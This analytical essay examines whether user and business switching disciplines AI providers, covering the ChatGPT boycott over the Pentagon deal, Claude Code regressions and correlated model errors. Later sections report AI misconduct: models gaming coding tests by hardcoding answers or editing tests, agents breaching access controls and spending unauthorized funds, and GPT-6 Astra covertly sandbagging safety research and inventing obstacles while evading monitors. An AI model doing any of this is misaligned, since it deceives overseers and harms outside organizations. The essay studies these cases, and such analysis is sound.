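Hours later, on February 27, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits use of its models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and use of the models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The models would run only on cloud servers, under OpenAI's safety systems, with its security-cleared staff involved.

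The Pentagon was also a dissatisfied customer. It left Anthropic over a refusal and had OpenAI as a replacement the same day. The Pentagon gained little by switching if OpenAI's terms were as strict as the company says. If they were looser, competition let the Pentagon get around Anthropic's refusal before any consumer could react.

### How many people left?

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday, February 28, than on Friday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Lee did not give the number of deletions on an ordinary day, so we can't tell what share of users left.

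A large percentage increase in deletions can mean a modest loss of users. Suppose that one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a figure invented for illustration. On that Saturday, about four in 1,000 would have deleted it. Deletions averaged three times their usual level over the first four days, and Sensor Tower later put their peak, in the week of March 9 to 15, at about the same level. If they stayed that high for all 16 days from February 28 to March 15, the extra deletions would add up to 3.2% of users.

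Deleting an app is also an imperfect sign of leaving, because some people will have kept using ChatGPT in a browser and others may have canceled a subscription without removing the app. Counts of active users avoid this problem. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and by another 5% on the Sunday, but many people use such apps less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2% and visits to the website were down 17%. Lee dates the previous week's figures to February 23, a Monday, so if she compared single days, the weekend may account for part of both declines.

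Claude's gains looked far larger because its audience was much smaller. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. Claude could therefore top Apple's US download chart that Saturday without ChatGPT losing much of its audience.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how many people switched at first. Claude's daily users in the US rose by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in all. Claude was one sixtieth of ChatGPT's size, so that gain equals less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users. The gap may have been narrower in the US. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* repeats Altman's February claim that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Claude had in the whole country. Texas has about 9% of the US population, so Claude's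 gain would equal about 2.4% of ChatGPT's American users. Even if every new Claude user had given up ChatGPT, the loss that weekend was probably no more than two or three percent.

Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports a much bigger number from the boycott's organizers, the QuitGPT campaign, which claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. The campaign counted people who had signed up on its website or shared a message on social media, as well as those who had canceled a subscription.

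Users also had different reasons for leaving. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* notes that some people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Others may have downloaded Claude just because it was in the news. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude's active free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year.

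### The amended contract

On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the original wording mentioned only "private information", which could have left the Pentagon free to use location records or browsing histories that anyone can buy from data brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

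The added text dealt only with surveillance. OpenAI announced no change to the clause on autonomous weapons or to the phrase "all lawful purposes". The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for argument about incidental surveillance. When Axios reported the change, the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it.

Axios attributes the amendment to a widespread backlash and says Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. In a message to employees that he later made public, Altman wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He did not mention lost customers in the passages Axios quoted.

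Exit is hard to separate from voice here because the same people often left and complained. Users posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude, and they posted more than 5,000 one-star reviews in a single day. OpenAI could tell from the complaints why users were deleting their accounts.

Lost customers alone probably did not force the change, because OpenAI amended the contract a week before deletions reached their weekly peak. It could watch its own figures hour by hour and may have feared the losses to come, but it was already facing public criticism that would have embarrassed even a company with no competitors. The amendment also did not quickly win people back, as the later peak shows. Some had probably not heard about it, and others may have thought it inadequate.

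The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI said the Pentagon had never planned to conduct such surveillance, and if so, neither side gave anything up by adding the new sentences. Making a model less flattering is riskier for a provider, because users may like the result less.

### Did the losses last?

Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT then led every day until the report in June, although by much less than before the boycott. The ChatGPT app kept growing despite the boycott and reached a billion monthly users worldwide in May.

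The effects seem to have lasted longer for Anthropic. Claude's share of the American audience rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) gives monthly traffic estimates from Similarweb. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, and have stayed at around 950 million since May. If most newcomers had been protesters who soon went back to ChatGPT, visits should have fallen by the summer.

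Rijo also reports that 45% of new users were still visiting Claude's website after six months, up from 25%. But this figure mostly covers people who joined before the boycott, because the data end in August and only those who joined by about February could be tracked for six months.

It is unclear how much of Claude's growth came from the boycott. According to PPC Land, Comscore, another measurement company, found growth of 130% between February and March, which fits the timing of the protest. But by PPC Land's dates, Claude's share of visits to AI websites rose from 2.2% to 6.0% between late March and late April, when Claude had already lost its lead in downloads. The protest might have introduced Claude to people who later recommended it to others, or the later users might have come for its abilities at work. Huang thinks many people who deleted ChatGPT switched to Claude, but attributes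 Claude's wider rise to rapid adoption by professionals and other committed users.

### Has a model's behavior ever had this effect?

The published accounts of the model faults described so far include no departure on this scale. Reports of the April 2025 flattery episode don't mention lost customers. Some people did cancel over GPT-5 that August, but many of them wanted a more flattering model back. In a short summary of the AI market, Huang links a surge in ChatGPT deletions to the Pentagon deal and mentions no surge caused by a model's answers, though a smaller one may have been left out.

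Grok's share of the chatbot app market reached a record 15.2% in January 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier, while governments were demanding that xAI stop Grok from undressing women in photographs. The figures come from Apptopia, a company that tracks apps, and are reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The scandal may not have caused any of that growth, but it evidently did not drive away enough users to stop it.

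The boycott met all the conditions for exit to work, but model faults rarely do. The contract was front-page news, so people didn't have to detect anything themselves, and it angered them. A well-known rival with a free app had just refused similar terms, and OpenAI knew exactly why people were leaving. Users of a flattering chatbot don't all notice the flattery at the same time, and they may disagree about whether it is a fault.

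A fault could still cause a similar exodus if it became a single public event. The screenshots of April 2025 came closest, but OpenAI withdrew the model so quickly that few people had time to leave. Complaints may sometimes get a fault fixed before users leave, so the fact that few left is weaker evidence that they did not care.

### ChatGPT's longer decline

ChatGPT had been losing share for more than a year before the boycott. Apptopia estimates share of the app market, Similarweb measures share of website visits, and Sensor Tower measures share of unique users across apps and the web. In Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), ChatGPT's share of unique users falls below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* gives the web figures up to the spring, and the newest web figure comes from Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026).

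| What is counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot apps (Apptopia) | 69.1% in January 2025 | 45.3% in January 2026 |
| Visits to AI websites (Similarweb) | About 76% in spring 2025 | About 53% in spring 2026, then 56.4% in October 2026 |
| Unique users, apps and web (Sensor Tower) | Above 50% until early 2026 | Below 50% in March 2026 |

The October figure suggests that ChatGPT has won back a little of its share. None of these numbers covers all AI use. Similarweb, for instance, leaves out Gemini's features in Google Search and Grok's in X.

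A provider can lose market share and still gain users. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visits to AI websites grew by 70% in a year. If ChatGPT's share of those visits fell from 76% to 53%, its own visits still rose by about 19%. This estimate is rough because the growth rate compares whole years and the shares compare single months. In the US, ChatGPT's traffic rose by 48% over the year to September, according to *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026). Rivals gained share mostly by attracting new use, some of it probably from ChatGPT's own customers.

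Better products explain part of the change. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in December Gemini's web traffic rose by 28% while ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the new model a positive driver of growth, and Google's image generator was popular at the same time. I found no sign that people switched because Gemini was more frank.

Unlike OpenAI, Google can also promote its chatbot through Android, which runs on billions of phones. The Decoder attributes much of Gemini's rise to an aggressive campaign there, including notifications that lead people from a search into a Gemini chat, and Sensor Tower also credits Android and Google's other services. Claude has no such advantage. Its website received 73.6% of its visits directly and only 0.46% from paid advertising, so most of its visitors had chosen to go there.

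Distribution can attract users whether or not a model behaves well. Someone who starts using Gemini because it is already on their phone isn't necessarily rejecting ChatGPT for its behavior, and the same notifications would still bring people to Gemini if it had the worse faults. On Apptopia's figures, ChatGPT's share fell by 23.8 percentage points in the year to January 2026, while Grok's rose by 13.6 and Gemini's by 10.5. Grok's larger gain suggests that users probably weren't switching to get better-behaved models.

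The long decline did change OpenAI's conduct, but perhaps not for the better. It contributed to the "code red" of December 2025, when Altman told staff to make better use of user signals. When customers leave without giving a reason, a provider tends to do whatever it thinks will bring them back, which may mean making the model more pleasing.

### What it costs to move

Users who switch assistants lose what the old one remembered, which may include their job, a child's allergy or the plot of a half-written novel. They may also have to relearn how to phrase requests, which they had worked out by trial and error. Both obstacles grow with use, so the longest-standing customers have the most to lose by switching.

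Providers that want to win customers have a reason to make switching easier. Anthropic had released a tool for importing memories into Claude shortly before the boycott began, and Lee mentions it as a possible sign of how seriously newcomers were taking the move. Claude's revenue from purchases in its US app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, so some people were paying for Claude as well as trying it.

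Easier switching strengthens the threat of exit. In the earlier invented example, flattery stopped being profitable once the share of users who left after noticing it rose from one in ten to about one in five. If half the people willing to leave were staying only because of their stored memories, a good tool for importing those memories elsewhere would be enough to produce that increase.

But the tool doesn't help users who never notice the flattery. It also works just as well for someone leaving a frank assistant for a more agreeable one. And if the new assistant receives a user's whole history on the first day, it has a record of which opinions to agree with.

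A user who imports their data into a new assistant still has to learn how it behaves, and may have to keep paying for the old one until a subscription runs out. Habit probably matters too. In August 2026, ChatGPT's website averaged 11.9 visits per user and Claude's averaged 8.6, a difference Similarweb attributes to how long people have had each product. Most of ChatGPT's users started in 2022 or 2023, while most of Claude's started in 2026.

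### People who use several assistants

Many users already have accounts with more than one provider, so they don't have to move. Estimates of how many vary widely. Apptopia found that one in five AI users has more than one AI app. In Zou's survey, more than twice that share relied on different assistants for different tasks. Some of the difference comes from what each source counted. App data, for example, would miss someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work.

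*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD, estimates chatbot use in 37 countries from Similarweb data. It counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because people who use a smaller chatbot almost always use one of those three as well. A small provider with a franker model would therefore seldom be its customers' only assistant. They could keep using ChatGPT for most purposes and turn to the franker model when they wanted criticism.

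This overlap complicates the market-share figures. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, and 50 of them start using Gemini as well. The two products' user counts now add up to 150, so ChatGPT's share has dropped from 100% to 67% even though nobody has left. Some of the decline in ChatGPT's share of unique users could have happened this way.

Counts of daily users can also miss a real drop in use. Suppose 30 of 100 daily ChatGPT users start taking half their questions to Gemini but still open ChatGPT every day. ChatGPT loses 15% of its questions and none of its daily users. Time spent would be a better guide. Huang reports that in 2026 the average user spent about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Claude's figure had risen by 40 minutes and Gemini's by 14, so people are relying more on the rivals they have tried.

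Using two assistants can help people notice flattery, as some of the Reddit users found, but it may also weaken the pressure on the provider at fault. Someone who gets empty praise for a business plan from ChatGPT can take the next plan to Claude without canceling or complaining. OpenAI would have to track which subjects people stop asking about to notice this, and even then it could not easily tell a disappointed user from one who had finished the plan.

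## Do business customers discipline providers better?

Businesses can check an AI model's work more easily than most individual users can. A software company can give the same hundred bug reports to two models, count how many of each model's fixes pass its tests, and move its spending to the better one. If a model praises code that doesn't work, the programmers usually find out when they run it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with a sister can't test the answer this way. So if competition corrects misbehavior anywhere, it should do so among business customers.

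### The case for business buyers

Many companies already pay two providers, so they can compare models without switching. Ramp, an expense management company, tracks AI payments by its American business customers. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 28.6 percentage points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both companies. Some months earlier, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the share paying both at 16%, up from 8% the year before. Ramp changed its methods in between (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), so some of the latest rise may be due to that change.

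According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, so the value of each of these customers (*V*) in the provider's calculation is very large. They are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies, which tend to have the staff to test a model properly.

Businesses do move their spending between providers. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates what companies spend on models through APIs, which let their own software send requests to a model. Over one year, Google's share of that spending fell from 21% to 9%, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers. Menlo attributes the shift to model capability. Losing share may not have hurt Google much. Business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold overall, and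 if API spending grew as fast, Google's API revenue more than doubled.

Buyers have clearly succeeded in getting lower prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the summer of 2026, and that some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The average price that businesses paid per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68. But a model's faults are harder for buyers to see than its price, which appears on the invoice.

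### Claude Code gets worse

In March 2026 developers began to complain about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which reads, writes and runs code on its own. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the best-known complaint, an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing any code to editing sooner. It also made more mistakes, needed more help, stopped too early more often and asked for permission it didn't need. She called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

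Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of this. He said Claude's reasoning had not shrunk, and that Laurenzo had probably misread the data because Anthropic no longer showed users the full reasoning. He confirmed that the company had lowered the tool's default "effort", which governs how long the model thinks. He said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens, and that a pop-up had told them about the change. He denied that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model.

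On April 23 the company published a fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the decline to three changes:

| Anthropic's change | Purpose | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits, since the tool sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things | March 26 to April 10 |
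| An instruction to keep answers short | Less wordiness | Results on one coding test dropped by 3% | April 16 to April 20 |

The users had been right that something was wrong. Willison (2026) pointed out that the faults were in the software around the models, not the models themselves. But Anthropic's account leaves some questions open, because the decline in Laurenzo's data starts in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny had mentioned another change in early February, which let the model decide how much to reason, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes.

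Anthropic needed customers to find these faults. Its own tests and its employees' daily use did not reproduce them at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff. The company credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. It undid all three changes and promised that more employees would use the public version and that it would test every change to the tool's built-in instructions more broadly.

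These customers' complaints were far more informative than a thumbs-down, but customers could easily have missed the smallest fault, the 3% drop. If that drop meant that a model solved 67% of tasks instead of 70%, a company would need to test each version on about 3,800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it gave both versions the same tasks. Anthropic itself found the drop only when it removed its instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests.

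The episode was also about the quality of Claude's work, and nobody accused Claude of flattering programmers. It is good evidence that a provider will fix a fault that skilled customers can document, but weaker evidence that it will fix faults they can't document.

### Did Anthropic lose customers?

Anthropic gained business customers while the complaints were at their height. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that, according to Ramp, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points to 34.4% in April, while the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points to 32.3%. Nolan adds that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

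Those totals may miss some dissatisfied customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts any business that made a payment that month. A company that moved most of its work to OpenAI but kept one Claude subscription would therefore still count. The consumer boycott of ChatGPT had also just brought Anthropic many new users, who could have outnumbered those leaving.

Even so, competition may have given the complaints more force. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and rivals were happy to discuss its troubles. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo obtained by CNBC that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power. Many people suspected that a computing shortage explained Claude's decline, but Anthropic denied this.

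Seven weeks is also a short time for a company to switch. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. For 45%, the new model did worse, and they had to rework the application or go back to the old model. VentureBeat asked about models, not providers, so many of these swaps may have been upgrades to newer models from the same provider.

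PayPal trained a smaller model further on its own examples for a shopping assistant, but later cut back on such training because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. An executive at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, would let one model finish another's work on a coding challenge but would probably stick with the existing model in a live system. A bank whose customer service runs on Claude would find it much harder to switch than a programmer who dislikes Claude Code and can try a rival's tool the same afternoon.

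### Models that cheat on tests

Programmers run automated tests to check the code a model writes, and some models have learned to pass the tests without doing the work. Suppose a test checks that a function sorts three particular lists of names. A model could write a function that recognizes those three lists and returns the expected answers. The function would pass the test but fail to sort any other list. This is a form of reward hacking, which Taucher (2025), quoting Anthropic, describes as satisfying the rules of a task but violating its purpose.

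During training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote expected answers directly into its code or altered the tests themselves. Developers complained about similar behavior after the release. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 in May, it advertised the new models as 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. The system card (Anthropic, 2025) also reports tests of reward hacking, though the company later corrected its numbers for one of them.

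An outside comparison supports the direction of the claim. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that Claude Opus 4 gamed its tasks less than Claude 3.7 did, and that OpenAI's o3 gamed them by far the most, often even when told not to. Buyers who cared about this fault could therefore choose a better model.

This is probably the best example of competition working as its defenders hope. Buyers could discover the fault when the code failed, they disliked it, and a provider used the fix to sell its next model. But Anthropic had seen the problem before its customers did, and would have had reasons to fix it anyway, since a model that cheats in training learns less of what its developers want to teach it. The sequence of events doesn't show how much the complaints contributed.

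The improvement also left much of the problem in place. A year later, Anthropic gave its models coding problems that had no honest solution, so the right response was to say they couldn't be solved. According to a summary of its results, *Reward Hacking*, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them, and on 37.5% when told not to. The newer Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5%, and on 20.0% when told not to, but Anthropic had not released it to the general public. Ordinary work includes fewer such problems, so these rates overstate how often customers see cheating. Telling a model not to cheat is a customer's most obvious remedy, but it can fail. In a separate test, where the models operated a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with that instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

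Comparing models can even favor one that cheats if the buyer relies on a number that the model can manipulate. If a company gives two sales agents a quota, one might fall short and report it, while the other meets the quota by recording a sale that never happened. The second agent will look better on the company's dashboard until someone checks whether the sale was real.

### OpenAI's agents and other people's systems

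After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of agents misbehaving. The page listed 19 incidents by October 16, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of the incidents until months later. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

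The Australian government was among those affected. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

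OpenAI's business customers did not leave in numbers large enough to show in survey results or revenue. In August, the month after the Hugging Face hack, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to run AI agents. OpenAI came first with 53 of 162 companies, ahead of Google with 39 and Anthropic with 18 (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI's revenue for July to September rose by nearly 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion. Revenue from businesses doubled, Sarah Friar said in an interview (东方财富网, 2026, *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

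That quarter ended only two weeks after the first reports under the new disclosure system, which Forlini (2026) covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Ramp's October figures are more useful because they cover the following month, and they show no sign that businesses punished OpenAI. The share of businesses paying OpenAI held steady, and their spending on its tokens rose by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. Growth might have been faster without the incidents, and a large company could still be planning to leave.

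Customers had understandable reasons to stay. The harm fell mainly on other organizations, and the cases Forlini describes in detail happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models. A company that used OpenAI's agents to answer customer emails may have seen no change in its own results. OpenAI still tightened its security by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and monitoring all of that activity for misbehavior. It had plenty of reasons to do this even if no customers left, including angry governments and the need to notify more than a hundred organizations.

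Grok's business sales also suggest that buyers pay little attention to harm to outsiders. Its developer, now called SpaceXAI, was involved in the scandal over undressed photographs in January. In October it gained business customers faster than any other AI provider in Ramp's data, rising 2.2 points to 6.3% of businesses. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding tool and a popular agent.

Some individual customers have even objected to a measure that could protect outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text, which would let others detect that AI had been involved. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) reports that users responded by saying on social media that they were canceling. EU rules will require the same of Anthropic's main rivals, so these customers may not be able to avoid watermarks by switching.

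### A fault that looks like a hard task

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a fault that even a careful buyer would struggle to find. Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when asked to help with safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in tasks described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% in tasks described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

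An ordinary customer would see only one version of each task. Astra left most of the items unfinished in both versions, so a customer would likely attribute a failure to the task's difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between versions, a customer would have to suspect that the description mattered and test about 490 items in each version. OpenAI's automated monitors, which are designed to look for misbehavior, mostly missed it.

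A customer could still catch a single instance. If the model reports that a file is missing, a programmer can look for the file. OpenAI's staff became suspicious in roughly this way, but they had many similar projects to compare and could run a controlled test. Most companies never ask a model to do safety research, so they would never encounter this fault. But the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so a business whose requests raise such doubts might get worse results without learning why. It could easily blame the difficulty of the job or its own instructions.

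### What companies look for in Chinese models

The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarizes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, which gives some idea of what American companies want. According to the report, companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models that anyone can download because the models are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk, so they had no reason to make the models sound attractive. They don't list honesty among the companies' reasons, although a company that says a model works well may partly mean that it gives truthful answers.

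Open models cost companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to Menlo's report, as cited by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Chinese models receive 89% of what American companies spend on open models. Menlo found that open models handle 19% of businesses' AI use but account for only 4% of their spending.

Running a downloaded model protects a company from surprises like those in Claude Code, since the developer can't change the company's copy. The company can also train some faults out of it. But the developer may never hear about those faults, and if the model was free to download, the developer loses no subscription when the company stops using it. The committee chairs also warned that removing the models from American companies' systems would take years.

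So far few companies have made this choice. In Ramp's August data, at most 6.4% of businesses that buy AI used open models. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, also from Ramp, had found no visible loss of customers for OpenAI or Anthropic, even though many businesses were sensitive to the cost of the most advanced models.

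## Do rival models share the same faults?

Hirschman argued that competing firms with the same defect simply trade unhappy customers, and AI providers are partly in this position. Their models make many of the same factual mistakes and generally side with the user. But some side with the user much more than others, and the models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know".

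### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models, A and B, each get 80 questions right on a 100-question test with four options per question. If their mistakes were unrelated, B would also miss about a fifth of the 20 questions A missed, or about four. They would pick the same wrong option on about a third of those four, or about one question.

Now suppose that A and B are both wrong on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 of them. A user who switches from A to B avoids 10 of A's 20 mistakes, compared with 16 if the mistakes were unrelated, but encounters 10 that A didn't make, so the total stays the same. The overlap matters more to someone who compares the two models' answers to catch mistakes. The answers differ on 14 of the questions that A gets wrong, which warns the user, but on the other 6 the models agree and the user gets no warning.

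Some agreement is due to chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard correction called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from their accuracy alone. For A and B, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.80 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so *k* is about 0.38. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

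Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a stricter measure, which counts only identical answers as agreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. If models A and B each give their chosen answer all the probability, their score is about 0.31.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For the 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. For the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

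Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how often they shared a wrong answer. On HELM, pairs from the same company did so only about 2 percentage points more often than pairs of similar accuracy from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression in the paper implies that two average models from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The best models available to a customer are therefore the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

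These numbers may slightly overstate how alike the models are. Good models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the overlap, especially for accurate models, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

Some models also favor a particular letter on multiple-choice questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that the largest common pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, followed the option letters rather than the questions. But the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference probably explains little of the overlap among leading models.

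The models Kim and colleagues studied date from about 2023 and 2024, and those that Goel and colleagues name, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are from 2024. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, tested on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one got wrong. They then corrected for chance agreement, which they estimated from how often the other models chose the same wrong answers. This accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

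On this scale, 0 means that two models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance. Models A and B in the example would score 0.17 if all wrong options were equally plausible. Real pairs among the most similar scored about 0.17, and those among the least similar scored about 0.09. Recent models' errors therefore still overlap, but the overlap can be about twice as large depending on which rival a customer picks.

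Tieman and Markou identified which pairs of models were alike without using the test questions. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the researchers ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each answer and compressed the pairs again, so that they could discount similarity that came only from using the same characters and keep similarity that came from the order of the characters.

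Similarity of meaning between answers didn't predict shared mistakes. The overlap in mistakes was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. A customer therefore can't find a more independent rival just by checking whether it gives different advice. The compression measure was a better predictor, though still a modest one. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, its link to shared mistakes had the same direction on all ten sets of questions but was statistically clear on only four.

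Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied predictions instead of factual questions. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of the events in 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. He concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". These models are also at least a generation old.

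That conclusion is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from how he measured errors. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even if they know nothing about each other. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used different kinds of questions. The direction of the models' errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a customer who switched among them would still have gotten forecasts that were too high on average.

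### When one model grades another

Companies that compare rival models often use an AI model to grade the answers, because it costs less than paying people. If the grader would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct.

Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves. The graders gave too little credit to more accurate models, since a grader can't recognize the right answer to a question it gets wrong. A company that uses its current model to assess a better rival may therefore underestimate what it would gain by switching.

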